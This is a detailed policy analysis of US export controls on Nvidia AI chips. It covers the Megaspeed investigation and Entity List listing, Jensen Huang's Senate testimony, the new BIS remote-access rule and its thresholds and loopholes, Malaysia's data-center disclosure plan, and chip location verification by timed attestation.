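Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, slightly more than Speedmatrix's price for each GB300 module that July. The comparison is rough because the systems may have been different models, but it suggests that the deposits could have covered the full cost of the hardware. Reuters had earlier reported that Apex made about $4.2 billion in advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies, so Apex seems to have actually paid much of this money.

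If so, Megaspeed owned servers that Alibaba's subsidiary had paid for in advance, held a claim on and expected to use. This arrangement did not itself send chips to China, and renting computing to a Chinese company was treated differently from shipping it the hardware. But if Speedmatrix had defaulted and Apex had taken the servers, the handover would probably have needed a US licence even inside Malaysia, because the licence requirement also covers companies outside China that have Chinese parents. A supplier that checked only the delivery address would have missed this, because the pledge appeared in records kept by lenders and borrowers.

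Collateral records have also surfaced in China. Bloomberg reported on filings that offered Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data center as security for a loan. It found no evidence tying that data center to Megaspeed, and the filings are unrelated to Speedmatrix's pledge to Apex. They are interesting as evidence because a lender wants to know that the goods exist and where they are, while a seller who receives an end-user statement will never get the goods back and has less reason to care. A borrower can still exaggerate, and a filing does not show how the hardware arrived. If the filings listed serial numbers, Nvidia could match them to the server maker that bought the chips, which would be a more useful first step than visiting Singapore again.

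### The Entity List notice

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The notice, Federal Register document 2026-23999, appeared two days later. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced computing goods, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. The listing applies to all items subject to the EAR, not only AI chips.

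That wording does not accuse Megaspeed of diverting anything, as Bot Mutiny's blog post *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. BIS is willing to be more direct when it has the evidence. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed an Indian company, AR Sales, because it had "diverted or attempted to divert" goods to Russia, and accused it of evasive or misleading behaviour that prevented end-use checks or made them inaccurate. BIS's published reason for listing Megaspeed contains neither charge, even though its agents had inspected the company. The agents may have found too little to support a stronger statement, or the Justice Department may not have wanted to reveal its case.

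Some press accounts, including *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026), describe the other six companies as Megaspeed's affiliates. That description is imprecise, since Apex belongs to Alibaba and MSFusion says it is independent. A Commerce official said only that all six had some link to Megaspeed (*US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, The Korea Times, 2026). Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

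The listing's reach is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that the notice omits a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing US technology. A BIS spokesman, Thomas Wackman, rejected this reading and said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now illegal wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. A Commerce official added that existing rules already cover all AI chips shipped abroad. If BIS is right about those rules, the missing footnote matters little for Nvidia servers and more for other equipment.

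The delay had a larger effect. Nvidia's no-sale list was internal, and the rest of the trade had no official public warning for another seventeen months. A reseller or data-center landlord that checked the Entity List in 2025 would not have found Megaspeed on it. Within a day of the listing, Malaysia said it would advise every data-center operator in the country not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

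Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said that the Commerce Department still had to explain why the listing took so long. Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who "had the pen", while President Trump later backed Lutnick. The Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Democratic lawmakers are examining whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation. A less suspicious explanation for the delay is that a public listing would have warned Megaspeed's executives while the Justice Department was still gathering evidence. This explanation became less convincing over time, because Megaspeed knew by June 2025 that it was under investigation.

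The lack of charges is also some evidence in Megaspeed's favour. In the Super Micro case, the grand jury returned an indictment about three months after the December inspection. Eighteen months after the inspection of Megaspeed, the Justice Department is still investigating. But cases that depend on records in several countries are slow, and Alice Huang, an important witness, may be out of reach. Gulf News, citing Bloomberg, reported that she is now in China.

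Megaspeed's current chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, says the company has hired a US law firm to review its stock of chips and its compliance. A count by serial number across every subsidiary would be the best evidence yet of whether anything is missing. Its reliability would depend on whether the lawyers physically inspected the machines and whether they worked from suppliers' records or Megaspeed's own list.

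### What Nvidia told the public and the Senate

In November 2025 Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. By then Megaspeed had been on Nvidia's no-sale list for five months, and prosecutors had obtained guilty pleas in the Houston case.

A year later, however, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was looking into whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had done so.

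Nvidia could not finish its inspections, so its claim of "no proof" is weak evidence of Megaspeed's innocence. BIS would rate such a check "unverified". Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Huang whether chips had been going to China when he gave the Bloomberg interview. He answered that, based on the investigations Nvidia had done by then, "we did not believe Megaspeed diverted chips to China". He may have honestly believed this, but he told the public that there was no diversion, which is a much stronger claim. It would have been accurate to say that Nvidia had not been able to check everything and had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

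Huang's opening statement was also narrower than it sounded. He said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China or would do so, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. The EAR's definition of knowledge does not require such a belief, so his statement could be true even if Nvidia broke the rules. This does not show that Nvidia did, and its decision to stop selling in June 2025 counts in its favour.

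The main unresolved question is what Huang knew and when. He testified that he could not recall when he heard about the no-sale listing, only that it was "sometime later", and that he had learned the details behind Teter's decision that same week. Teter had testified a day earlier, and The Korea Times calls the two accounts contradictory. The chair of a House panel, which had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours two days before the Senate hearing, also said that Nvidia's lawyer had contradicted him. If anyone told Huang about the listing before the Bloomberg interview, he described a customer's record as clean while knowing that his own lawyers had cut that customer off. If nobody did, he was speaking publicly about diversion without knowing about that decision.

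Huang also listed changes at Nvidia, including a senior compliance post, a vice president for global intelligence, a board committee on national security and export controls, and Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for detecting smuggled chips. Most of these would help Nvidia notice suspicious customers, but Nvidia did notice in Megaspeed's case, and the problem was who was told.

### A chief executive's tie to the customer

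Jensen Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed during the June 2025 inspection. The company says she left in August 2025. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, an accusation Beijing calls "groundless". MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, citing CNN, reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion on whether she was a spy, and that officials disagreed about the evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her. Jensen Huang says he never gave her sensitive information and did not think she was a spy.

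The relationship would matter to export control even if every spying allegation turned out to be false. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes Warren's opening statement, in which she said, "The main questions here are not about who Mr. Huang slept with." A compliance team needs to know whether a personal tie changed how Nvidia treated a customer that it had reasons to doubt. A chief executive who trusts the person running a company may give its explanations too much credit. Employees who know about the relationship may hesitate to put the customer on hold, even if nobody asks them to go easy.

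Senator Ruben Gallego pointed out that Huang learned of the government's investigations during the period when he said the affair was taking place. Huang told neither Nvidia's board nor the government about the relationship. The board therefore could not consider it when he discussed Southeast Asian sales or diversion, or ask him to step back from decisions about Megaspeed.

The best evidence that the relationship did not protect Megaspeed is that Teter stopped sales to it while Alice Huang was still running the company. Jensen Huang says Teter did so without involving him. That is convenient for him but plausible, since a general counsel who has received a request from federal investigators has good reason to act alone. The listing is weaker evidence about the preceding year, when Jensen Huang knew that the government was investigating Megaspeed and Nvidia had not yet cut it off. Nobody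 has published evidence that he intervened for Megaspeed during that time.

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, saying that his return posed no national security risk. He told senators that the head of security would now report directly to him. That change would not have helped with Megaspeed, because the chief executive was the one with the conflict of interest. If the new board committee had existed in June 2025, Teter could have reported the refused inspections to directors who had no connection to Alice Huang.

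## Renting out the chips instead of moving them

Through remote access, a barred company can rent a server's computing power over a network while the server stays in the rack where its buyer declared it. An engineer in Shanghai can log in, upload data, train a model and download the result without any change in the server's country or owner. According to The New York Times, Alibaba did this with chips that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ran in Johor.

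Such rental was generally lawful until a new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and Chinese companies rented on a large scale. On *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis called ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-center capacity in a few years, a lot of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

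### Why companies thought rental was allowed

The EAR cover goods, software and technology, and a data center that rents out computing sends its customer none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR".

In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, the rule did not expressly state that chips were "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on them. Renting looked even safer after May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework of worldwide chip licences.

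However, Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement from the same month that made it a red flag to supply chips to a data center that would train AI models for Chinese companies. The concern was that the models might be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A seller that knew of such a customer was supposed to ask questions, but the statement did not ban the sale.

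According to WilmerHale, BIS now says that section 744.23 of the EAR already required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, meaning that it used more than half of the computing. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review describes the position as retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

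The companies seem to have the better argument where a Chinese customer only rented the chips. BIS had told them that its rules did not cover the service, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access, which Congress has not passed. BIS may have backed the bill only to remove doubt about a power it thought it already had, but a data-center operator reading its published advice in 2024 could hardly have guessed that.

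Nvidia may have had the 50 per cent line in mind. It told cloud partners to cap Chinese customers at 49 per cent of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). That cap would make it harder for Chinese customers to become a partner's main users, but it applies to the partner's new business rather than to the computing in any one data center.

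### Thirty-two racks in Indonesia

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal described one rental arrangement. Tom's Hardware, PC Gamer and Fudzilla retold its reporting and name the same parties. Aivres, the Californian server maker that also supplied Megaspeed, sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. The user was INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai. Each rack holds 72 chips, so Indosat got 2,304 chips for about $100 million, or roughly $43,000 each.

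Fudzilla dates the sale to mid-2024, but that is probably when the companies agreed on the order, because Nvidia had barely begun to ship GB200 racks by the end of that year.

Nvidia first sold the chips to Aivres. Both are American companies, so the sale was domestic and needed no export licence. Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer. But Aivres was not blacklisted and could keep buying from Nvidia as long as it followed US export rules.

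Aivres then sold the racks to Indosat. At the time, exports to an Indonesian buyer without a Chinese parent did not need a licence, so Aivres could export the racks under the symbol NLR ("no licence required"). Indosat, the declared buyer, was a real company and, as far as anyone has reported, kept the machines.

Aivres found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat before Indosat bought the racks, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites the Journal's sources. A contract to rent out computing is not an export, and BIS's advice put the service itself outside the EAR. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen who heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. His citizenship would not have helped INF Tech buy the racks, because the licence requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters, but INF Tech did not need to buy them.

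Under BIS's new reading of the old rule, the most important detail is that Aivres introduced the customer. If INF Tech used more than half of the data center's computing, BIS could say the export had needed a licence all along, and Aivres could not easily claim it did not know who the user would be. On the reading that companies generally relied on in 2024, the whole arrangement was lawful, so Aivres could openly introduce a Chinese customer, whereas Liaw and Chang allegedly forged papers and staged dummy servers to hide one.

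### What the new rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication while BIS was still collecting public comments. According to BIS's announcement (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

Its main addition is section 744.24 of the EAR. Anyone who exports advanced chips or servers, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, that the hardware is going to a data center that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. Country Group D:5 covers the countries under a US arms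 embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The data center can be in any country.

The licence requirement also applies after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian operator lawfully imported 1,000 H100 chips in 2025 to serve local hospitals, and in 2027 it wants to rent 800 of them to a company in Hangzhou. No hardware moves, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, so the operator must get a licence first. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs the licence even if it had no part in the original export.

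Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the rule's preamble also covers indirect access, where a data center's customer is not Chinese but trains AI models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. The preamble would therefore cover a data center that rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean startup training a model for a firm in Shenzhen. It is less clear how the preamble applies if the startup sells the same chatbot to 500 companies, one of them Chinese.

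The threshold applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites on a shared network that lets them pool resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay below it just by splitting a cluster between neighboring buildings.

Suppliers have to find out who the data center's customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects them to obtain and keep records of the data center's own customer checks, including whether Chinese owners directly or indirectly control any customer. If the data center cannot or will not supply enough information, that is a red flag, and the law presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the flag before shipping. A supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient that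 a later change to restricted use needs BIS's permission. This notice may be useful in court, because an operator that has received one will struggle to claim it thought it could rent out the chips without restriction.

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, but it still presumes denial when a company with a Chinese parent wants to buy the chips. On paper, a Chinese company in Malaysia therefore has a better chance of being allowed to rent a large cluster than to buy one. This makes some sense, because a data-center operator can cut off a customer's access, while a server that has gone to Shenzhen is hard to recover.

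Data centers that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and applying within that period is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that the period ends on 17 February 2027. Data centers that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the exemption does not cover systems that incorporate generative models.

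Separately, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS chose these countries because of what it calls a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The exemption covers only the five-country licence, so an American cloud company in Johor can receive chips without one but still needs a licence under section 744.24 to rent a large cluster to ByteDance.

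The Indonesian sale would need a licence on two grounds if Aivres made it today, for its destination and for its user.

BIS's legal authority is less secure than the wording of the rule suggests. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, and WilmerHale doubts that this clearly covers a service that a foreign company provides with hardware it already owns. BIS responds that it regulates the transfer of the chip to a new use, not the service. A court would have to decide whether a server that has not moved or changed hands has been transferred. The uncertainty matters most for operators that already have their chips, because new shipments from the United States are plainly exports.

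### How many chips make 12 million

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch calculated a similar figure of 750 H100 or H200 chips.

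It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia rates a GB200 rack at 180 petaflops in 16-bit operations, or 2,500 trillion operations a second for each of its 72 chips. That is a TPP of 40,000 per chip, so 300 chips total 12 million. Four racks hold 288 chips, just below the limit, and a fifth puts the operator over it. At the price Indosat paid, 300 chips cost about $13 million.

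Indosat's 32 racks total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. Megaspeed promised Alibaba's subsidiary about 717 million TPP in a single supplementary agreement, or sixty times the threshold.

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for low-volume orders allowed more than twice as much without a licence. That exception was 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), which would have covered about 1,700 H100s. The exception capped what a buyer could receive, whoever its customers were, while the new threshold counts only the computing that an operator provides to or for restricted companies. A data center with 50,000 chips and no such customers is therefore below the threshold.

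The limit also applies to computing speed rather than total computing. Read literally, it would cover a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend but not one that rents 700 all year, although the second does far more computing.

### What an operator can still hide

The customer is the easiest thing for a dishonest operator to hide. The operator can sign its contract with a Singaporean company whose director is a nominee and file a certificate of incorporation as proof that it checked. When the server maker asks for the customer records, it receives a complete set and sees no red flag. Like the end-user statement, these records are written by the party with the most to lose from an honest answer. The presumption of knowledge should work better against operators that prefer not to ask about their customers, since missing records now stop a sale, but it does little against operators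 that falsify their records.

An operator can also split the computing across sites. It might put four GB200 racks in each of eight halls, cut the network links between the halls, and argue that they are not linked data centers. This would slow the training of a large model, because the chips involved have to exchange data constantly. It would matter much less to a customer running finished models or many small experiments, since each hall can do that work separately. The linking test therefore addresses BIS's concern about training better than its concern about running models.

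An operator may be able to avoid the licence requirement without lying, by splitting its computing among several customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes that the rule does not make clear whether an operator must add together the computing it provides to separate restricted companies. If it need not, Indosat could rent four racks to each of eight unrelated Chinese firms and fill all 32 without a licence under section 744.24. Otherwise, it would need a licence for the fifth rack. A dishonest operator could exploit the first reading by renting to one firm posing as eight.

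A customer can split its demand without the operator's help. The threshold applies to one data center or a linked group, so a Chinese company that rents 288 GB200 chips from each of ten unconnected operators seems to stay below it everywhere. The company would still have 2,880 chips, more than INF Tech had through Indosat. If it uses a different intermediary each time, each operator may be unaware of the other nine rentals.

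The rule also seems to leave out data centers inside the United States. It covers exports and transfers abroad, so section 744.24 may still allow a Chinese company to rent a chip that stays in Texas.

### Who could notice

As with Speedmatrix's servers in Johor, an inspector who counted Indosat's racks would have learned nothing about the customer, and each chip would have passed a location check. Inspectors have to identify the customer from contracts, payments and access logs.

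The operator's own staff are best placed to notice that a client is hiding who uses the chips. A support engineer may find that every request from a supposedly Singaporean client comes from the same team in Shanghai, and the finance department may notice that a third company pays the bills. Employees could report this, but an account manager who is paid per contract has a reason not to. Access logs may not reveal the real user, because a customer can log in through a server in another country and an operator that wants to hide the customer can keep incomplete logs.

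Server makers can also know a lot, at least when they bring together the two sides of a rental deal. If Aivres arranged the same deal today, it would already know the answer to the question BIS now expects suppliers to ask a data center. Lenders may also see useful evidence. A bank that finances a new cluster normally asks who will rent it, since the rent repays the loan, and would probably notice large advance payments from a Chinese technology group. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule creates compliance problems for financial institutions, among others.

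Colocation operators, which provide the building, power and cooling while tenants install their own servers, know much less about how the chips are used. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that such operators "may have limited visibility" over who ultimately uses the computing. Operators do know how much electricity each tenant uses.

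### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia, which hosts much of this capacity, is planning a law that would require data centers to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the plan on 12 November 2026, saying that some companies had rented space in local data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them, The Vanguard USA reports. The government has approved 117 data-center projects, and 55 were operating by then. Operators will also have to pay for electricity capacity that they reserve but do not use.

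Comparing the two figures could expose servers that have left the country. A data center that declares 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers should draw about ten megawatts at full load, so a site that never draws more than one would be suspect. Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. With 200 of those servers missing, the site would draw about eight megawatts at full load, but so would all 1,000 running at 80 per cent of their rated power. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that the authorities would need to know how much power the cooling and other equipment uses, and which chip models are installed, since Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000. New chips may also sit in boxes for months before they are switched on. The article concludes that reliable verification needs physical audits or some way to track individual chips. Johari did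 not say whether operators would have to disclose serial numbers or admit inspectors.

Neither figure would reveal a rental. A rack serving a company in Shanghai draws the same power as one serving a bank in Kuala Lumpur, and the import count is identical. The plan also requires operators to name their hyperscale customers, meaning the very large cloud companies, which is more useful. That might reveal Alibaba if it signed under its own name, but a startup the size of INF Tech is not a hyperscaler and could easily fall outside the requirement.

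Malaysian law does not obviously forbid rental either. Asked about Megaspeed's subsidiary, Johari said that if it bought chips for its own use in data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). His answer does not address who uses the chips that a data center owns, which is the main question under section 744.24.

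By 24 November the trade ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times. Tan thought this understandable, because operators had never had to disclose this information and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. A week later Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

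BIS could supply part of that list from export filings. The filings would be incomplete, since a server shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan to Johor may never appear in one, and they would repeat any false name that a pass-through company had given. Malaysia compiles its import counts separately, so they would be a useful check on the US records, but the bill that covers data centers will probably not reach parliament until 2027, after the February deadline for existing rentals.

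### Enforcement capacity and cost

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists country selection, enforcement capacity and compliance costs as open questions about the rule, of which enforcement capacity looks like the most serious. BIS already left some end-use checks unfinished when it only had to locate hardware. It now has to assess who uses the computing power of data centers in dozens of countries, process licence applications for five large markets, and decide within 90 days on existing rentals. An operator that applies promptly may still miss the deadline because BIS is slow.

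Host governments could help enforce the rules, and BIS has threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Threats will not help much where a government does not know what the rules require. Malaysia told its operators to comply and promised to inform all 117 projects once Washington communicated the requirements, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Almost a week after the rule took effect, the ministry had not issued an official notice because it was waiting for clarification.

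The country list can also be evaded. Someone who wants to divert physical servers can now set up a buyer in a country that is not on it, though the controls on remote access apply everywhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries as diverters start using them, but by then some chips will have gone there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also imposes a licence requirement on the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

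Compliance will cost honest operators money. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that they may have to renegotiate contracts to learn about their customers' customers and measure the computing they provide across their whole customer base. Law firms earn fees from advising on such problems and may overstate them, but operators cannot design their measurements until BIS resolves the ambiguity about separate customers. Small operators will probably suffer most, since large cloud companies already have staff who screen customers. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, and CNA reports that analysts think tighter scrutiny could slow growth.

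The rule's strongest deterrent is that BIS can cut off an operator's supply of future chips. This gives an operator that wants Nvidia's newest racks every year good reason to turn away a doubtful customer. The deterrent is much weaker for an operator that already has the hardware it needs and a Chinese tenant willing to pay for several years in advance.

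## Checking location on the chip itself: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

A visitor to a data center sees only the servers that the operator shows them, and only on that day. With location verification, a landmark (a server at a known place) instead sends messages over the network, as often as the landmark's operator wants. This only helps against the diversion of hardware. A chip in Johor passes even if a customer in Shanghai is using it remotely.

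### How a quick reply limits the distance

Each recent Nvidia data-center chip contains a secret key, which it can use to sign a statement called an attestation. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it. Nvidia describes its attestation software as serving "confidential computing environments", where customers process sensitive data on machines someone else owns. Engineers did not design attestation for export control.

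A location check also times the chip's reply. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and returns the signature. When the reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. The number has to be new each time, because otherwise an owner could record a chip's replies in Johor, ship the chip to Shenzhen and play the recordings back from a computer left in Johor.

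No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, the distance *d* from landmark to chip satisfies

d ≤ c × t / 2

or 150 km for every millisecond of round trip. Light in glass fibre is about a third slower, so over a real cable a millisecond of round trip usually means 100 km at most. The 150 km figure is the safe one for a check, since nobody can beat it.

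Suppose a chip in Malaysia returns a valid signature to a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 750 km of Singapore, an area that includes the whole Malay Peninsula south of Thailand and part of Sumatra. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be in China. Any reply under 13 milliseconds would also rule out China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply, and at least 26 over fibre.

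A smuggler could not defeat this check by leaving a small computer in the Malaysian data center to forward the number to Shenzhen, because the number would still have to reach the chip and the signature would still have to come back. Relays, congestion and roundabout cables can only add delay, so the landmark can repeat the check a hundred times and keep the fastest reply.

A quick reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may only reflect a poor connection. A chip legitimately in Johor, for example, could take 40 milliseconds to reply. A diverted chip will reply slowly or not at all, and regulators would have to decide in advance how to respond to either.

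### Borders, signing time and private cables

How well the check works depends on how far the landmark is from China. The distances below are approximate, and the times use the strict 150 km figure.

| Landmark | Nearest part of China | Slowest reply that still rules China out |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, almost 2,000 km | about 13 ms |
| Bangkok | Yunnan, just over 800 km | about 5 ms |
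| Taipei | Fujian coast, about 170 km | about 1 ms |

A reply from a chip in southern Taiwan to a landmark in Taipei would take about three milliseconds over fibre, so a chip correctly reported as being there would fail. Using more landmarks would solve this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several landmarks can narrow down a location: each reply time places the chip within a circle around one landmark, and the chip must be inside all the circles. It also says that unusually high accuracy could be valuable for chips close to the border of a restricted country.

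The measured response time also includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply. If signing took 20 milliseconds, a chip next door to the Singapore landmark would reply in just over 20, and the bound would grow to about 3,000 km, which includes Shenzhen. The landmark's operator could subtract the usual signing time, but the result would then be reliable only if nobody found a way to make a chip sign faster. Someone who cut the time from 20 milliseconds to 12 could make a chip look 1,200 km closer than it was.

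Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that owners could also use dark fibre (cable laid but not yet in use) and other fast links to shorten reply times, so that a chip seems to be somewhere else. This is consistent with the arithmetic above because it depends on how the landmark's operator converts time into distance. Internet routes are indirect, so an operator may assume that a millisecond usually means only 50 km, which gives a smaller and more useful circle. A direct private cable at 100 km per millisecond would then make a chip appear half as far away as it is. For Singapore there is no reason to take this risk, because the strict bound leaves plenty of room. The tighter estimate would be tempting in Taipei, where a mistake would matter most.

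### What the check takes for granted

The chip's reply proves its location only if its secret key has never left the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could sign replies on a laptop in Singapore while the chip ran in Shenzhen. It is uncertain how hard this would be. An attacker could reload old firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, to use a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), H100s seem to have some protection against this, but it is probably not secure enough, so new chips might be necessary.

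The landmark must also record times accurately, since whoever controls it can write down a shorter one. Avellar and Grunewald list this as a separate form of attack. They expect chip manufacturers to run the landmarks, so Nvidia would operate the equipment that tests where its own customers have put its products. That is awkward, but Nvidia would also have more to lose than most operators if it were caught falsifying the results.

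Finally, a signature identifies a chip but not its owner. Someone has to record which key went to which buyer and where that buyer said the chip would be, and an insider at the server maker could falsify that record like any other. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry where owners would register each chip's location. If there is no registry, a landmark might confirm that a chip is in Malaysia without anyone noticing that its buyer was supposed to be in Texas.

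The check also cannot locate a chip until someone installs it and connects it to a network. According to The Korea Times, Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that data centers often kept servers in their boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. In that time, a server could go from the port to a warehouse and on to China without missing a check.

A deadline for each chip's first reply could expose the diversion. By a rough estimate, the Super Micro servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 held 13,600 chips. If Super Micro had made the sale conditional on a first reply within 60 days of delivery, all of them would have been overdue by mid-July, before the audit at which the defendants allegedly showed dummy servers. Company-1 could have blamed construction delays, and the missing replies alone would not have proved that the chips were in China.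 But the compliance team would have had a list of 13,600 chips that had not replied, which is harder to dismiss than a doubt about a lease.

Attestation can also help on-site inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first, then having a powered-on chip attest to its identity. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried serial-number stickers, but a dummy has no key, so it could not have signed an attestation.

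### From open problem to product

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (July 2024) listed verifying a chip's location as an unsolved question and stated that nobody could then know where an exported chip was or who owned it. One of its research questions was how to protect on-chip geolocation against fake GPS signals. Timing the chip's reply avoids this problem because the chip does not report a position.

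Two designs from the same year, by Aarne and colleagues and by Brass and Aarne, became the usual references for the timing method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which cites both, rated the method as highly feasible in June 2025, but expected it to take two to four years and called its precision relatively low. That precision is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

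By September 2025 researchers had demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Avellar and Grunewald called the prototype rudimentary. A year later they said the United States could implement the method in about one year, and rated its effectiveness high. Of the six ways of checking location they compared, on-site inspections and short-notice requests to return a chip got the same rating, but both are more intrusive.

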